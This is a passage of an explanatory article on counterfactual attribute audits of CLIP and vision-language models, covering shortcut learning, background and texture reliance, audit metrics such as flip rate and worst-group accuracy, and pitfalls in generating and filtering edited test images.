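# Counterfactual attribute audits of CLIP and vision-language models

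## How these models reach an answer, and what a shortcut is

A counterfactual attribute audit tests an image-recognition system by changing one thing in a picture and keeping the rest the same as far as possible. The tester may repaint an object, move it to another setting, or add or remove something beside it. The system should still recognise a cow that has been moved to a beach, but it should change its answer about a car's colour when a red car is repainted blue. Researchers run these tests because they cannot tell from a system's accuracy on ordinary photographs which part of a photograph produced the answer.

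Most of the audits concern CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and later vision-language models. The audits usually compare these models with ImageNet classifiers, an older kind of system.

### Three kinds of model

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training. An ImageNet classifier is a neural network trained on those images and their class labels. The body of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer holds one row of weights for each class, and multiplying the features by a row gives that class's score. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the body and the last layer together until the correct class tends to score highest. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels show the cow.

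CLIP is a contrastive model, which scores how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each turn their input into a vector (an embedding) in a shared space. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length one. It ranges from −1 to 1.

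Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs, where N was 32,768. The model computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N numbers in all, of which only N belong to true pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j. The loss for image i is then

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a number learned in training that sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. A matching loss runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images. Lowering the two pulls true pairs together and pushes the other pairings apart. There is no list of classes anywhere in this procedure.

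To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and takes the class whose text lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\text{image embedding},\ \text{text embedding of "a photo of a } c\text{"}\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on the task. Suppose a photograph shows a polar bear on snow, and the three candidate texts have invented similarities of 0.29 for "polar bear", 0.27 for "arctic fox" and 0.20 for "snowmobile". The rule picks "polar bear". Multiplying the scores by 100, the largest scale Radford and colleagues allowed, and normalising them with a softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.01%. The choice depends on a gap of 0.02 between the top two scores. Each score compares a text with the entire picture, so some of the 0.29 may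 come from the snow, but the scores don't show how much.

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy slightly, because web captions are seldom single words and a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has both the bird and the machine under "crane"). Replacing the bare name with "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, without using any of ImageNet's training images. But two models can reach the same accuracy using different cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) points out that because a zero-shot model is not retrained for the task, any correlations it absorbed in pretraining pass directly to the user.

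A generative vision-language model writes its answer in words. Most current ones share a three-part design, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025): an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image. The connector, often a small network, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted patches together with the question and generates the answer token by token, each step depending on the image, the question and the text so far, a procedure that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out in full. In symbols, for an image x, a question q and an answer a,

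$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

where f is the language model, Z the converted patches and emb(q) the embedded question.

That formula comes from Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They joined an image encoder of 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a connector of 50 million, and trained only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, the system scored 56.8%. It still scored 42.3% without the images, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. The system can therefore get much of its score from the question, the answer options and what the language model already knows. Developers more often train the parts together, so the proportions will differ in other systems, but any model of this design can draw on the question's text and the language model's knowledge,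 which an ImageNet classifier doesn't have.

A generative model may also inherit tendencies from contrastive models like CLIP. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which introduces an open generative model, notes that earlier systems took their image encoders from SigLIP or DFN, both contrastive models.

### Shortcuts and legitimate context

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Many papers call it a spurious feature. For example, if nearly every polar bear in a training set stands on snow, a network can do well on that set by detecting snow, but it may then fail to recognise a polar bear on grass. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a CLIP model, which recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

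Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images and contain the same misleading cues, such as snow. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer matched shape. It was meant to learn shape, but a rule based on position fitted the training images equally well.

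In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a person would use, or does harm. All four objections apply to a well-known pneumonia detector that picked up a metal marker hospital staff place in the corner of an X-ray. The correlation between polar bears and snow is harder to judge, because it holds for most wild polar bears and a person would use it too. Bell and Wang also observe that a non-causal correlation can be useful. For example, the brightness of the night helps to predict the tides because the moon drives both.

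People use surroundings to recognize objects. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. Seeing the full scene rather than only the box around the object multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. Context helps most when the object itself is hard to make out, as when the ice around a distant white smudge is good evidence of what the smudge is.

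The wrong context misleads people as well. In *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), people's accuracy on large objects was 77.4% with almost no surroundings and 59.0% when the objects sat in an unsuitable scene. For the smallest objects, the figures were 10.1% and 5.9%. Viewing time was again very short, and people would presumably do better with more time, but it is too strict to hold a model to the standard of a person who is never fooled.

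The model that Bomatter and colleagues built gives a more usable one. It makes one prediction from the object alone, $y_t$, and another from object and context together, $y_{t,c}$, and combines them as

$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

where p is its estimated confidence in the first prediction. When the object is clear, p is near one and the surroundings hardly count; when it is blurred or tiny, they count for a lot. By this standard, using the background becomes a fault only when the object is visible and the background overrides it. An audit that puts a clearly visible bear on grass tests for that fault, whereas one that blacks out the bear and finds that the model still guesses "polar bear" has shown only that the background carries information.

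### ImageNet classifiers by 2020

Before CLIP appeared, it was already well documented that ImageNet classifiers use backgrounds and that a background can override the object. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gave an early example, in which recognition algorithms identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by cutting the objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes and pasting them onto other backgrounds. In one version the backgrounds came from pictures of the same class, and in another from a random class. Both versions contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the background's contribution. Models pretrained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds than with same-class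 ones; ResNet-50 fell from 82.3% to 76.3%.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made a classifier predict the background's class. About 35% of the test images were classified correctly with their own background but incorrectly with a random one. More accurate models handled changed backgrounds better, even though they also extracted more information from backgrounds. This complicates comparisons between generations, because a newer model may look less dependent on backgrounds only because it is better overall. Models also still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on progressively less related backgrounds, and all 35 of their models, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew.

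The other famous finding is that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's 22.1%. When the same network was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, so the texture bias came from the training images more than from the architecture.

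Later work has narrowed that conclusion. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the repainted pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which favours shape. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shape by shuffling small patches, compared with 76% for people. A model may therefore favour texture when it conflicts with shape, yet not need it to classify ordinary photographs. The evidence better supports the view that these classifiers rely on small local parts.

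### What captions could change

Captions contain more detail than labels, which plausibly weakens shortcuts. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) supports this mathematically for simplified, linear encoders. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier trained on labels can predict "cow" more easily from the grass than from the animal, because grass varies less. A contrastive model has to distinguish each cow picture from the others in the batch, and the grass they share doesn't help with that. Captions can also carry information between classes. For example, a wolf photograph's caption that mentions a leafless tree helps the model learn to separate "tree" from "green leaves", which the label "wolf" can't do. Both mechanisms require detailed captions, and captions that only repeat the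 label bring no benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether this explains CLIP's behaviour. Xue and colleagues were replying to Fang and others, who had concluded from experiments that the behaviour came from the diversity of the web images and that the captions contributed little. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own theoretical analysis that the contrastive objective adds no robustness.

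The argument in the other direction starts from the same loss. Contrastive training rewards anything that helps to match a picture with its text, and if captions of polar bears often mention snow or the Arctic, snow is part of the correct match. Words printed in a picture can help too, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read some of them. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested the idea on models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images. For each pair of words they computed the pointwise mutual information,

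$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a companion. CLIP's accuracy on the object followed the PMI of the pair almost exactly (a correlation of 0.97), with a gap of 14 points between the most and least usual pairings. Generated images of odd pairs might simply be worse images, but pasting a small companion object into real photographs produced a similar gap of 10 points. The pattern also carried over to LLaVA, a generative model built on CLIP, which tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that commonly occur together, whatever the image showed.

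CLIP can also generalize beyond the pairs it saw in pretraining. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occurred together in pretraining. They could predict its performance from how often each object had appeared separately. This is compatible with the earlier result if CLIP can recombine objects it knows but performs worse when the combination is unusual.

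Web-scale pretraining may therefore have made models less dependent on shortcuts than ImageNet classifiers, or it may have given them different shortcuts. Rerunning the old tests is not enough to tell which. A test set built around the known weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers can show whether those weaknesses have shrunk, but it may not reveal shortcuts learned from the captions.

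## What a counterfactual edit measures

A counterfactual audit can look for shortcuts of any origin, because the tester chooses which factor to vary. It compares the model's answers on an image x and an edited version x′ that differs in one factor, f(x, t) and f(x′, t), while the text t stays the same. For a contrastive model, t is the list of candidate descriptions, and for a generative vision-language model it is the question. Before running the model, the tester has to determine whether x′ has the same correct answer as x.

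### Answer-preserving and answer-changing edits

An answer-preserving edit to an image leaves the correct answer to a question the same, and an answer-changing edit makes a different answer correct. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) made both kinds by removing objects from photographs, and called the first invariant and the second covariant. For example, removing a person should not change the answer to a question about the colour of a surfboard, but removing one of the counted objects should lower the answer to a counting question by one.

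A model fails an answer-preserving edit when its answer changes. If the edit was clean, the model's answer depended on something irrelevant to the question. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, since a model that answered "polar bear" to every image would pass every such edit to a picture of a polar bear. A model may also use two cues, each sufficient by itself. When a tester moves a bear from snow to grass, the model may give the same answer because of the bear's shape, even though it would have relied on the snow in a blurrier picture.

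A model passes an answer-changing edit by giving the new correct answer, which a model that always gives the same answer can't do. A model that fails may repeat its old answer, either because it didn't detect the change or because something else outweighed it, such as a learned association between chickens and two legs. It may also respond to the edit but give a new wrong answer. These failures have different causes, so it helps to count them separately.

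Some edits are hard to classify. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edits the features that a generative model cites when it explains an answer. Suppose the model says it recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Erasing the headlights does not make "car" wrong, because the tyres and windscreen still support it, so the model may fairly repeat its answer as long as it stops citing headlights. Ding and colleagues count a failure as evidence against the explanation, but take a pass to mean only that these edits exposed no inconsistency.

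### The measures

Take N pairs of images. Let $y_i$ and $y'_i$ be the correct answers for the original and edited image in pair i, and $a_i$ and $a'_i$ the model's answers. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The most common measure is the accuracy drop:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a'_i = y'_i]$$

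The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changed:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a'_i]$$

The accuracy drop and the flip rate can differ widely. Suppose a model is tested on 100 image pairs with answer-preserving edits and gets 80 of the original images right. After the edit, 12 answers go from right to wrong, 7 go from wrong to right, and the rest stay the same. Accuracy falls by only 5 points, to 75%, because the 7 gains offset some of the 12 losses. The flip rate is 19% because it counts both. It would also count changes from one wrong answer to another, but this example has none.

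Agarwal and colleagues found a more extreme case in a simple question-answering network. Removing irrelevant objects turned 7.44% of its answers from right to wrong, 6.93% from wrong to right and 3.53% from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, though nearly 18% of the answers changed. The corrections show that the removed objects had affected the output. Agarwal and colleagues argue that corrections should almost never happen by chance when a network chooses among 3,000 answers, but this underestimates the chance rate, because a network's second choice is right far more often than a random answer.

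An edit can also weaken an answer without changing it. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, measure this as the change in the probability of the correct class:

$$\Delta p = \big|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\big|$$

In the invented polar bear example, a similarity of 0.29 gave the bear a probability of about 88%. If a new background lowers that similarity to 0.275 and leaves the others alone, the probability falls to about 62%. The model still picks the polar bear, but Δp is 26 points. Because Δp is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether an edit raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. For a contrastive model, it also depends on which other descriptions are on the list. To cover every candidate answer k, not just the correct one, a tester can use the total variation distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions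 to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

For answer-changing edits a flip is desirable, so the flip rate has to give way to other measures. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, use pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both images correctly, together with a collapse rate. The collapse rate covers only pairs in which the model got at least one image right, and gives the share of those in which it repeated the same answer:

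$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{\#\{i : \text{at least one answer right and } a_i = a'_i\}}{\#\{i : \text{at least one answer right}\}}$$

Among the 24 generative models tested, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of pairs and collapsed on 50.6%, while the much newer GPT-5.5 solved 78.6% and collapsed on 5.8%. Kimi K2.6 solved only 41.6% but collapsed on 2.9%, so most of its errors were misreadings of the changed picture. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished these errors from failures to respond to the change.

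When an edited image contradicts common knowledge, the tester can name the expected wrong answer in advance, such as "2" for the legs of a three-legged chicken. Writing $b_i$ for that answer, the share of prior-consistent errors is

$$\frac{\#\{i : a'_i = b_i \text{ and } a'_i \neq y'_i\}}{\#\{i : a'_i \neq y'_i\}}$$

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, report a related figure, the bias rate, which is the share of all answers, rather than of errors, that match the prior. The five generative models they tested had an average bias rate of 75.70% and an average accuracy of 17.05%, so roughly nine in ten errors matched the prior. The two measures differ more for accurate models. If a model makes 5 errors in 100 answers and all 5 match the prior, its bias rate is 5% but its share of prior-consistent errors is 100%.

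Worst-group accuracy needs no pairs. The tester divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in group g. Two classes and one two-valued shortcut give four groups, and a second two-valued shortcut gives eight. Worst-group accuracy shows poor performance on a group even when that group makes up little of the test set. The CLIP model that recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass would average about 95% on a set with nine snow pictures for every grass picture, but its worst-group accuracy would still be 70.91%. Because the measure is the lowest of several figures, it is also sensitive to chance, especially if the rarest group contains few images.

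### Where the images come from

Testers obtain their images in four main ways.

| Source | What it controls | What it leaves loose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs sorted by context | Realism; the labels for class and context | Pose, lighting, sharpness and anything else that differs between the groups |
| Pasted composites | The object's pixels, and how often each object appears with each background | Cut edges, mismatched light or scale, implausible positions |
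| Rendered scenes | Everything in the scene, and the correct answer | Whether the result carries over to photographs |
| Edits by an image generator | Most of the original picture | Failed edits, side effects and traces of the generator |

In one example of sorted photographs, Sarridis and colleagues group CelebA's pictures of celebrities by hair colour and gender to test whether contrastive models recognise blond men and blond women equally well. No image in such a set has an exact counterpart. Polar bears photographed on grass may live in zoos, where the photographer stands closer and the light is different, so a gap between the groups may come from any of these differences. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, consider it infeasible to collect minimal pairs from existing photographs because even pictures that fit the same caption vary so much.

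Pasting makes images somewhat less realistic but makes it possible to balance their attributes. UrbanCars, the other bias test that Sarridis and colleagues use, combines two kinds of car with two kinds of background and two kinds of companion object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Comparing composites with one another largely cancels the effects of pasting, as in the experiment with same-class and random-class backgrounds, but comparing them with untouched photographs would not.

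For rendered scenes, a program draws both pictures from a description of their contents and computes the answer for each. Zhu and colleagues made 515 of their 687 pairs this way, from 13 templates, and the other 172 by editing pictures from a collection of visual mathematics problems. Rendering suits puzzles, flags and chessboards better than animals, because results on drawn animals may be a poor guide to results on photographs.

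Image generators can make realistic edits, but with less control. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a text. Changing one word of the text can change the whole picture. Replacing a child's remote control with a toy, for example, may also change his face, his clothes and the room. Le and colleagues limit these changes with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the links between words and image regions from one picture when generating the other. An instruction-following editor instead takes a finished picture and a command such as "remove the backpack". Either method can produce an image that doesn't match the text. Annotators looked at each of Le and colleagues' images and chose between the original and altered captions. They picked the intended caption 79% of the time for images made from original captions and 67% of the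 time for images made from altered ones.

### From a changed answer to reliance on a factor

Suppose a tester removes a backpack from a photograph and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model relied on the backpack, the tester has to make three assumptions, any of which can be false: that nothing else changed, that the label for the edited image is right, and that the image has not become strange in some other way.

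An image editor may change much more than its target, because it also regenerates pixels it should leave alone. The most direct control is to run the editor without asking for a change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on 500 photographs with the generative model Qwen3.5-9B, which had to judge whether a sentence was true of the picture. Removing an object flipped 9.4% of the answers, and passing the picture through the editor without a requested change flipped 3.6%. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The removals did have an effect, but without this control, an audit would have attributed to them many flips that the editor could cause by itself. Other editors do less damage. For example, reconstructing the images in LANCE left accuracy almost unchanged.

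A tester can also check where the pixels changed. The same 2026 study discards a pair if more than a fifth of the picture changed or less than half of the changed area lies within the target object's outline. Ding and colleagues also compare changes inside and outside the target. Such checks catch damage to the background but miss side effects within the target. Prabhu and colleagues describe an edit from "woman" to "lifeguard" that also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If a model's answer changed after that edit, the location of the changed pixels would not show which of the three differences caused it.

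The label can become wrong even when the editor does exactly what the text asks. One of Prabhu and colleagues' photographs belongs to the class "space bar" and shows a typewriter. Turning the typewriter into a stapler is supposed to preserve the answer, but staplers have no space bar, so a model is right to change its answer. People therefore have to check the labels. In a sample of 50 LANCE images, human judges found the original label still plausible for 95%. The remaining 5% matter because ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 5.8 points on the edited images, and in the worst case bad labels could explain most of that drop. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. Two annotators label each image without knowing which answer the editor was aiming for, and the image stays in the set only if both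 give that answer.

Strangeness is harder to rule out, because many counterfactual images are strange by design. A model may give the wrong number of legs for a five-legged dog because it has learned to associate dogs with four legs, because generated pictures differ subtly from photographs, or because it counts badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues use two controls to separate these explanations. They make the ordinary and altered images with the same generator, so both sets carry its traces. They also test the same skill on simple abstract pictures that have no usual answer. If a model can count plain shapes and the legs of generated four-legged dogs, but still answers "4" for the dog with five, the learned association is the most likely explanation. The controls don't rule out every other explanation, since an extra leg may be harder to see than a shape on a blank page.

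### When CLIP selects the edits that test CLIP

Checking thousands of edits by hand is expensive, so many researchers let CLIP do it. Le and colleagues generated 100 candidate pairs for every pair of captions and dropped those in which an image and its caption had a cosine similarity below 0.2. From the remainder they kept the pair with the highest directional similarity:

$$\text{CLIP}_{\text{dir}} = \frac{(T' - T)\cdot(I' - I)}{\lVert T' - T\rVert\,\lVert I' - I\rVert}$$

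T and T′ are CLIP's embeddings of the original and altered captions, and I and I′ are its embeddings of the two images. The score is high when the image embedding moves in the same direction as the caption embedding.

The procedure is reasonable for testing other models, but circular for testing CLIP. If an editor makes a correct change that CLIP's image encoder doesn't register, the image embedding won't move in the direction of the caption, and the filter will tend to discard the pair as a failed edit. Suppose 100 edits are all correct and CLIP can detect 70 of them. If the filter keeps only those 70, CLIP scores 100% on the resulting test, because the 30 edits it would have failed on have been removed. Le and colleagues recognise the problem and call CLIP "not suitable" for their retrieval test, although they include it in a second test that compares matching scores.

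With answer-preserving edits, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because a filter that favours edits with a clear effect on CLIP's embeddings could make CLIP look more sensitive to edits than it is. Prabhu and colleagues selected edits by directional similarity and then found that CLIP lost 8.0 points of accuracy, compared with 4.2 to 6.4 for three ImageNet classifiers. The filter may explain part of that gap.

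Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) partly solved this problem in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They generated sets of images showing the same occupation with people of different race, gender or build, and dropped sets in which CLIP detected the intended attributes in too few images. They tuned the filter's thresholds to match their own hand labels, and in a sample the filter raised the share of images that fitted their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. They then tested six contrastive and related models for skewed search results, and CLIP was among the two least skewed. Because they had used CLIP to filter the images, its rank is less reliable than the other models'.

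A CLIP filter also favours typical pictures, according to *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026), but an audit most needs the unusual ones. Among generated images of ten everyday classes, those with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical examples of their class than to the varied ones, and this held when two unrelated image encoders measured the distance. A high CLIP score also doesn't establish that an edit worked. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) reports that its generated images match descriptions of the object and setting better than pictures from a search engine do, but it used CLIP to score the match.

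Using generative models raises a similar concern when the test images and the models being tested come from the same company. Vo and colleagues used Gemini and GPT-4o to create their animal and logo images, then tested Gemini and OpenAI models, among others. They reviewed every image by hand and found the same failures across model families, so the shared origin is unlikely to explain the result. CLIP audits can guard against the equivalent problem by having people who do not know the intended answer decide which edits to keep, or by using rendered scenes, where a program supplies the answer.

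## Edits to the background and setting

Most background edits leave the correct answer unchanged, but it is hard to edit the background without changing the object. Testers replace the background, blank it out, cover it with noise or block the model from processing it, and each method has its own side effects.

### Replacing the background

The simplest method is cutting and pasting. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) uses eight kinds of animal and vehicle and eight kinds of background, such as sky, sea and building, all from the public photograph collection COCO. A program cuts out each object along the outline supplied by COCO, scales it to a fixed size and places it in the centre of a background crop that contains no other labelled object. Every object appears once on each kind of background, so scores for different backgrounds are based on the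 same objects.

Each object also appears in three control images. The first is the original photograph. The second shows the object on plain grey, to test whether a model recognises it without a background. The third shows the object pasted back onto its original photograph, so any change in the model's answer from the first image comes from the pasting.

Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, in which each kind of object had a different background and the classifiers made the most errors. Li then tested another 20 on this pairing with new photographs, but excluded six because pasting alone had changed their accuracy by more than one percentage point. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Since Li hadn't used these 14 to choose the pairing, different ImageNet classifiers seem to share some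 associations. The effect varied greatly with the object and background. Compared with plain grey, buildings lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points and clouds lowered it by only 4, while no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2.

An image generator can instead create a new background around the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP, on ImageNet photographs from 20 classes with altered backgrounds. The model scored 97.52% on the originals and 97.14% with the background removed. Its accuracy fell to 92.00% on backgrounds with conflicting colours and 90.10% on those with conflicting textures, so a conflicting background can make the model misclassify an object it can usually recognise alone. Accuracy rose to 99.62% when the generator created the background from the class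 name, perhaps because the new background contained clues to the answer.

Fathi and colleagues ran the same test on a diffusion classifier, which adds noise to the picture and chooses the text that best helps an image generator predict that noise. Its accuracy fell much further, from 91.43% on the originals to 72.38% with conflicting textures. Both systems learned from captioned web images and use the same text encoder, so learning from captions doesn't by itself determine how much a model relies on backgrounds. The way the model computes its scores probably matters too.

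### Blanking out the background

When a model fails on a new background, the background may have caused the error, or the model may be unable to recognize the object. Blanking out the background helps to distinguish these explanations, as Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Spurious Feature Eraser*. They chose pairs of animals that are hard for models to tell apart and live in different places, then prompted image generators such as DALL-E to show each animal in the other's setting. The resulting images showed camels on grassland, deer in deserts, and spiders on beaches, where one would expect crabs. They discarded images that lacked the intended animal.

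Ma and colleagues had CLIP ViT-B/32 label images as "spider" or "crab". It did worst on spiders on beaches, where its 42% accuracy was below chance. They then used a segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, to mask everything except the animal. Accuracy rose to at least 90.4% in every group. For camels and deer, accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.4% to 87.2%. CLIP could evidently recognise these animals, but the setting often influenced its answer more than the animal did.

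The result was different on Waterbirds, an older test made by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 40.0%, about the same as for the spiders, but masking the background raised it only to 51.5%. Most of those errors probably have another cause, such as trouble sorting bird species into "waterbird" and "landbird". Accuracy on the unmasked pictures alone would not have shown this difference. The spider result doesn't show how often backgrounds mislead CLIP in general, because Ma and colleagues looked for difficult pairs.

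### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) used noise, which degrades part of an image without removing it, to compare how much 42 models depend on the main object and on everything around it. They first found the five internal features of an ImageNet-trained network that best predicted each class. Paid annotators looked at images and heatmaps for each feature and decided whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be part of the main object, or "core", and 630 to be spurious.

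The heatmaps of the core features together mark the object's region, which the researchers enlarged a little to cover the whole object. Write $\tilde{c}$ for this mask, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, and z for random noise. The image with corrupted surroundings is

$$x^* = x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-\tilde{c})$$

where σ sets the strength of the noise and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Replacing $1-\tilde{c}$ with $\tilde{c}$ corrupts the object instead. The noise thus covers everything outside the object, including areas that no one had labelled as spurious.

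Some models tolerate noise anywhere, which would make them look indifferent to both regions. Singla and colleagues therefore compute the relative core sensitivity,

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{A_C - A_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

where $A_C$ is accuracy with noisy surroundings, $A_S$ accuracy with a noisy object, and $\bar{a}$ their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. A higher score means that the model depends more on the object.

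| Model | No noise | Noisy surroundings | Noisy object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 12.2% |

CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 7.67 points with noise in the background and 17.25 with noise on the object, and it had the lowest RCS of all 42 models. Comparing it with the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 would exaggerate the effect of CLIP's training, because ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scores low even when trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP models still score lower than ImageNet-trained models of the same architecture, by 18 points for ResNet-50 and 6 for ViT-B/32.

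Noise in the surroundings reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy about as much as it reduced that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP's low RCS comes mainly from how little its accuracy fell when the noise was on the object. It may have inferred the answer from the surroundings or seen the object through the noise, and RCS only partly separates these possibilities. The choice of images also favours ImageNet classifiers, since the test uses images that strongly activate the features of an ImageNet-trained network. ResNet-50 scores 92% on them, well above the 76–80% that versions of it reach on the standard ImageNet test.

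### Masking regions inside the model

Noise and blank areas make a picture look unlike anything in the training data. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoid this by leaving the pixels alone and cutting off CLIP's access to part of the picture. Their method relies on the structure of the vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches (14 × 14 of them in ViT-B/16) and computes an embedding for each. It has three steps:

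1. A clustering algorithm, K-means, groups patches with similar embeddings. One cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. In every layer of a transformer, each patch gathers information from the others according to a set of attention weights. The method sets the weights on one cluster's patches to zero in all layers, so the rest of the network works as if those patches were missing.
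3. It computes the similarity between image and text again. If s is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster k, the cluster's importance is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$, which the method then divides by the sum over all clusters.

Suppose a picture has two clusters, a polar bear and snow, and its similarity to "polar bear" is 0.29. If removing only the bear lowers the similarity to 0.17 and removing only the snow lowers it to 0.26, the drops are 0.12 and 0.03, so the bear accounts for 80% of the importance and the snow for 20%.

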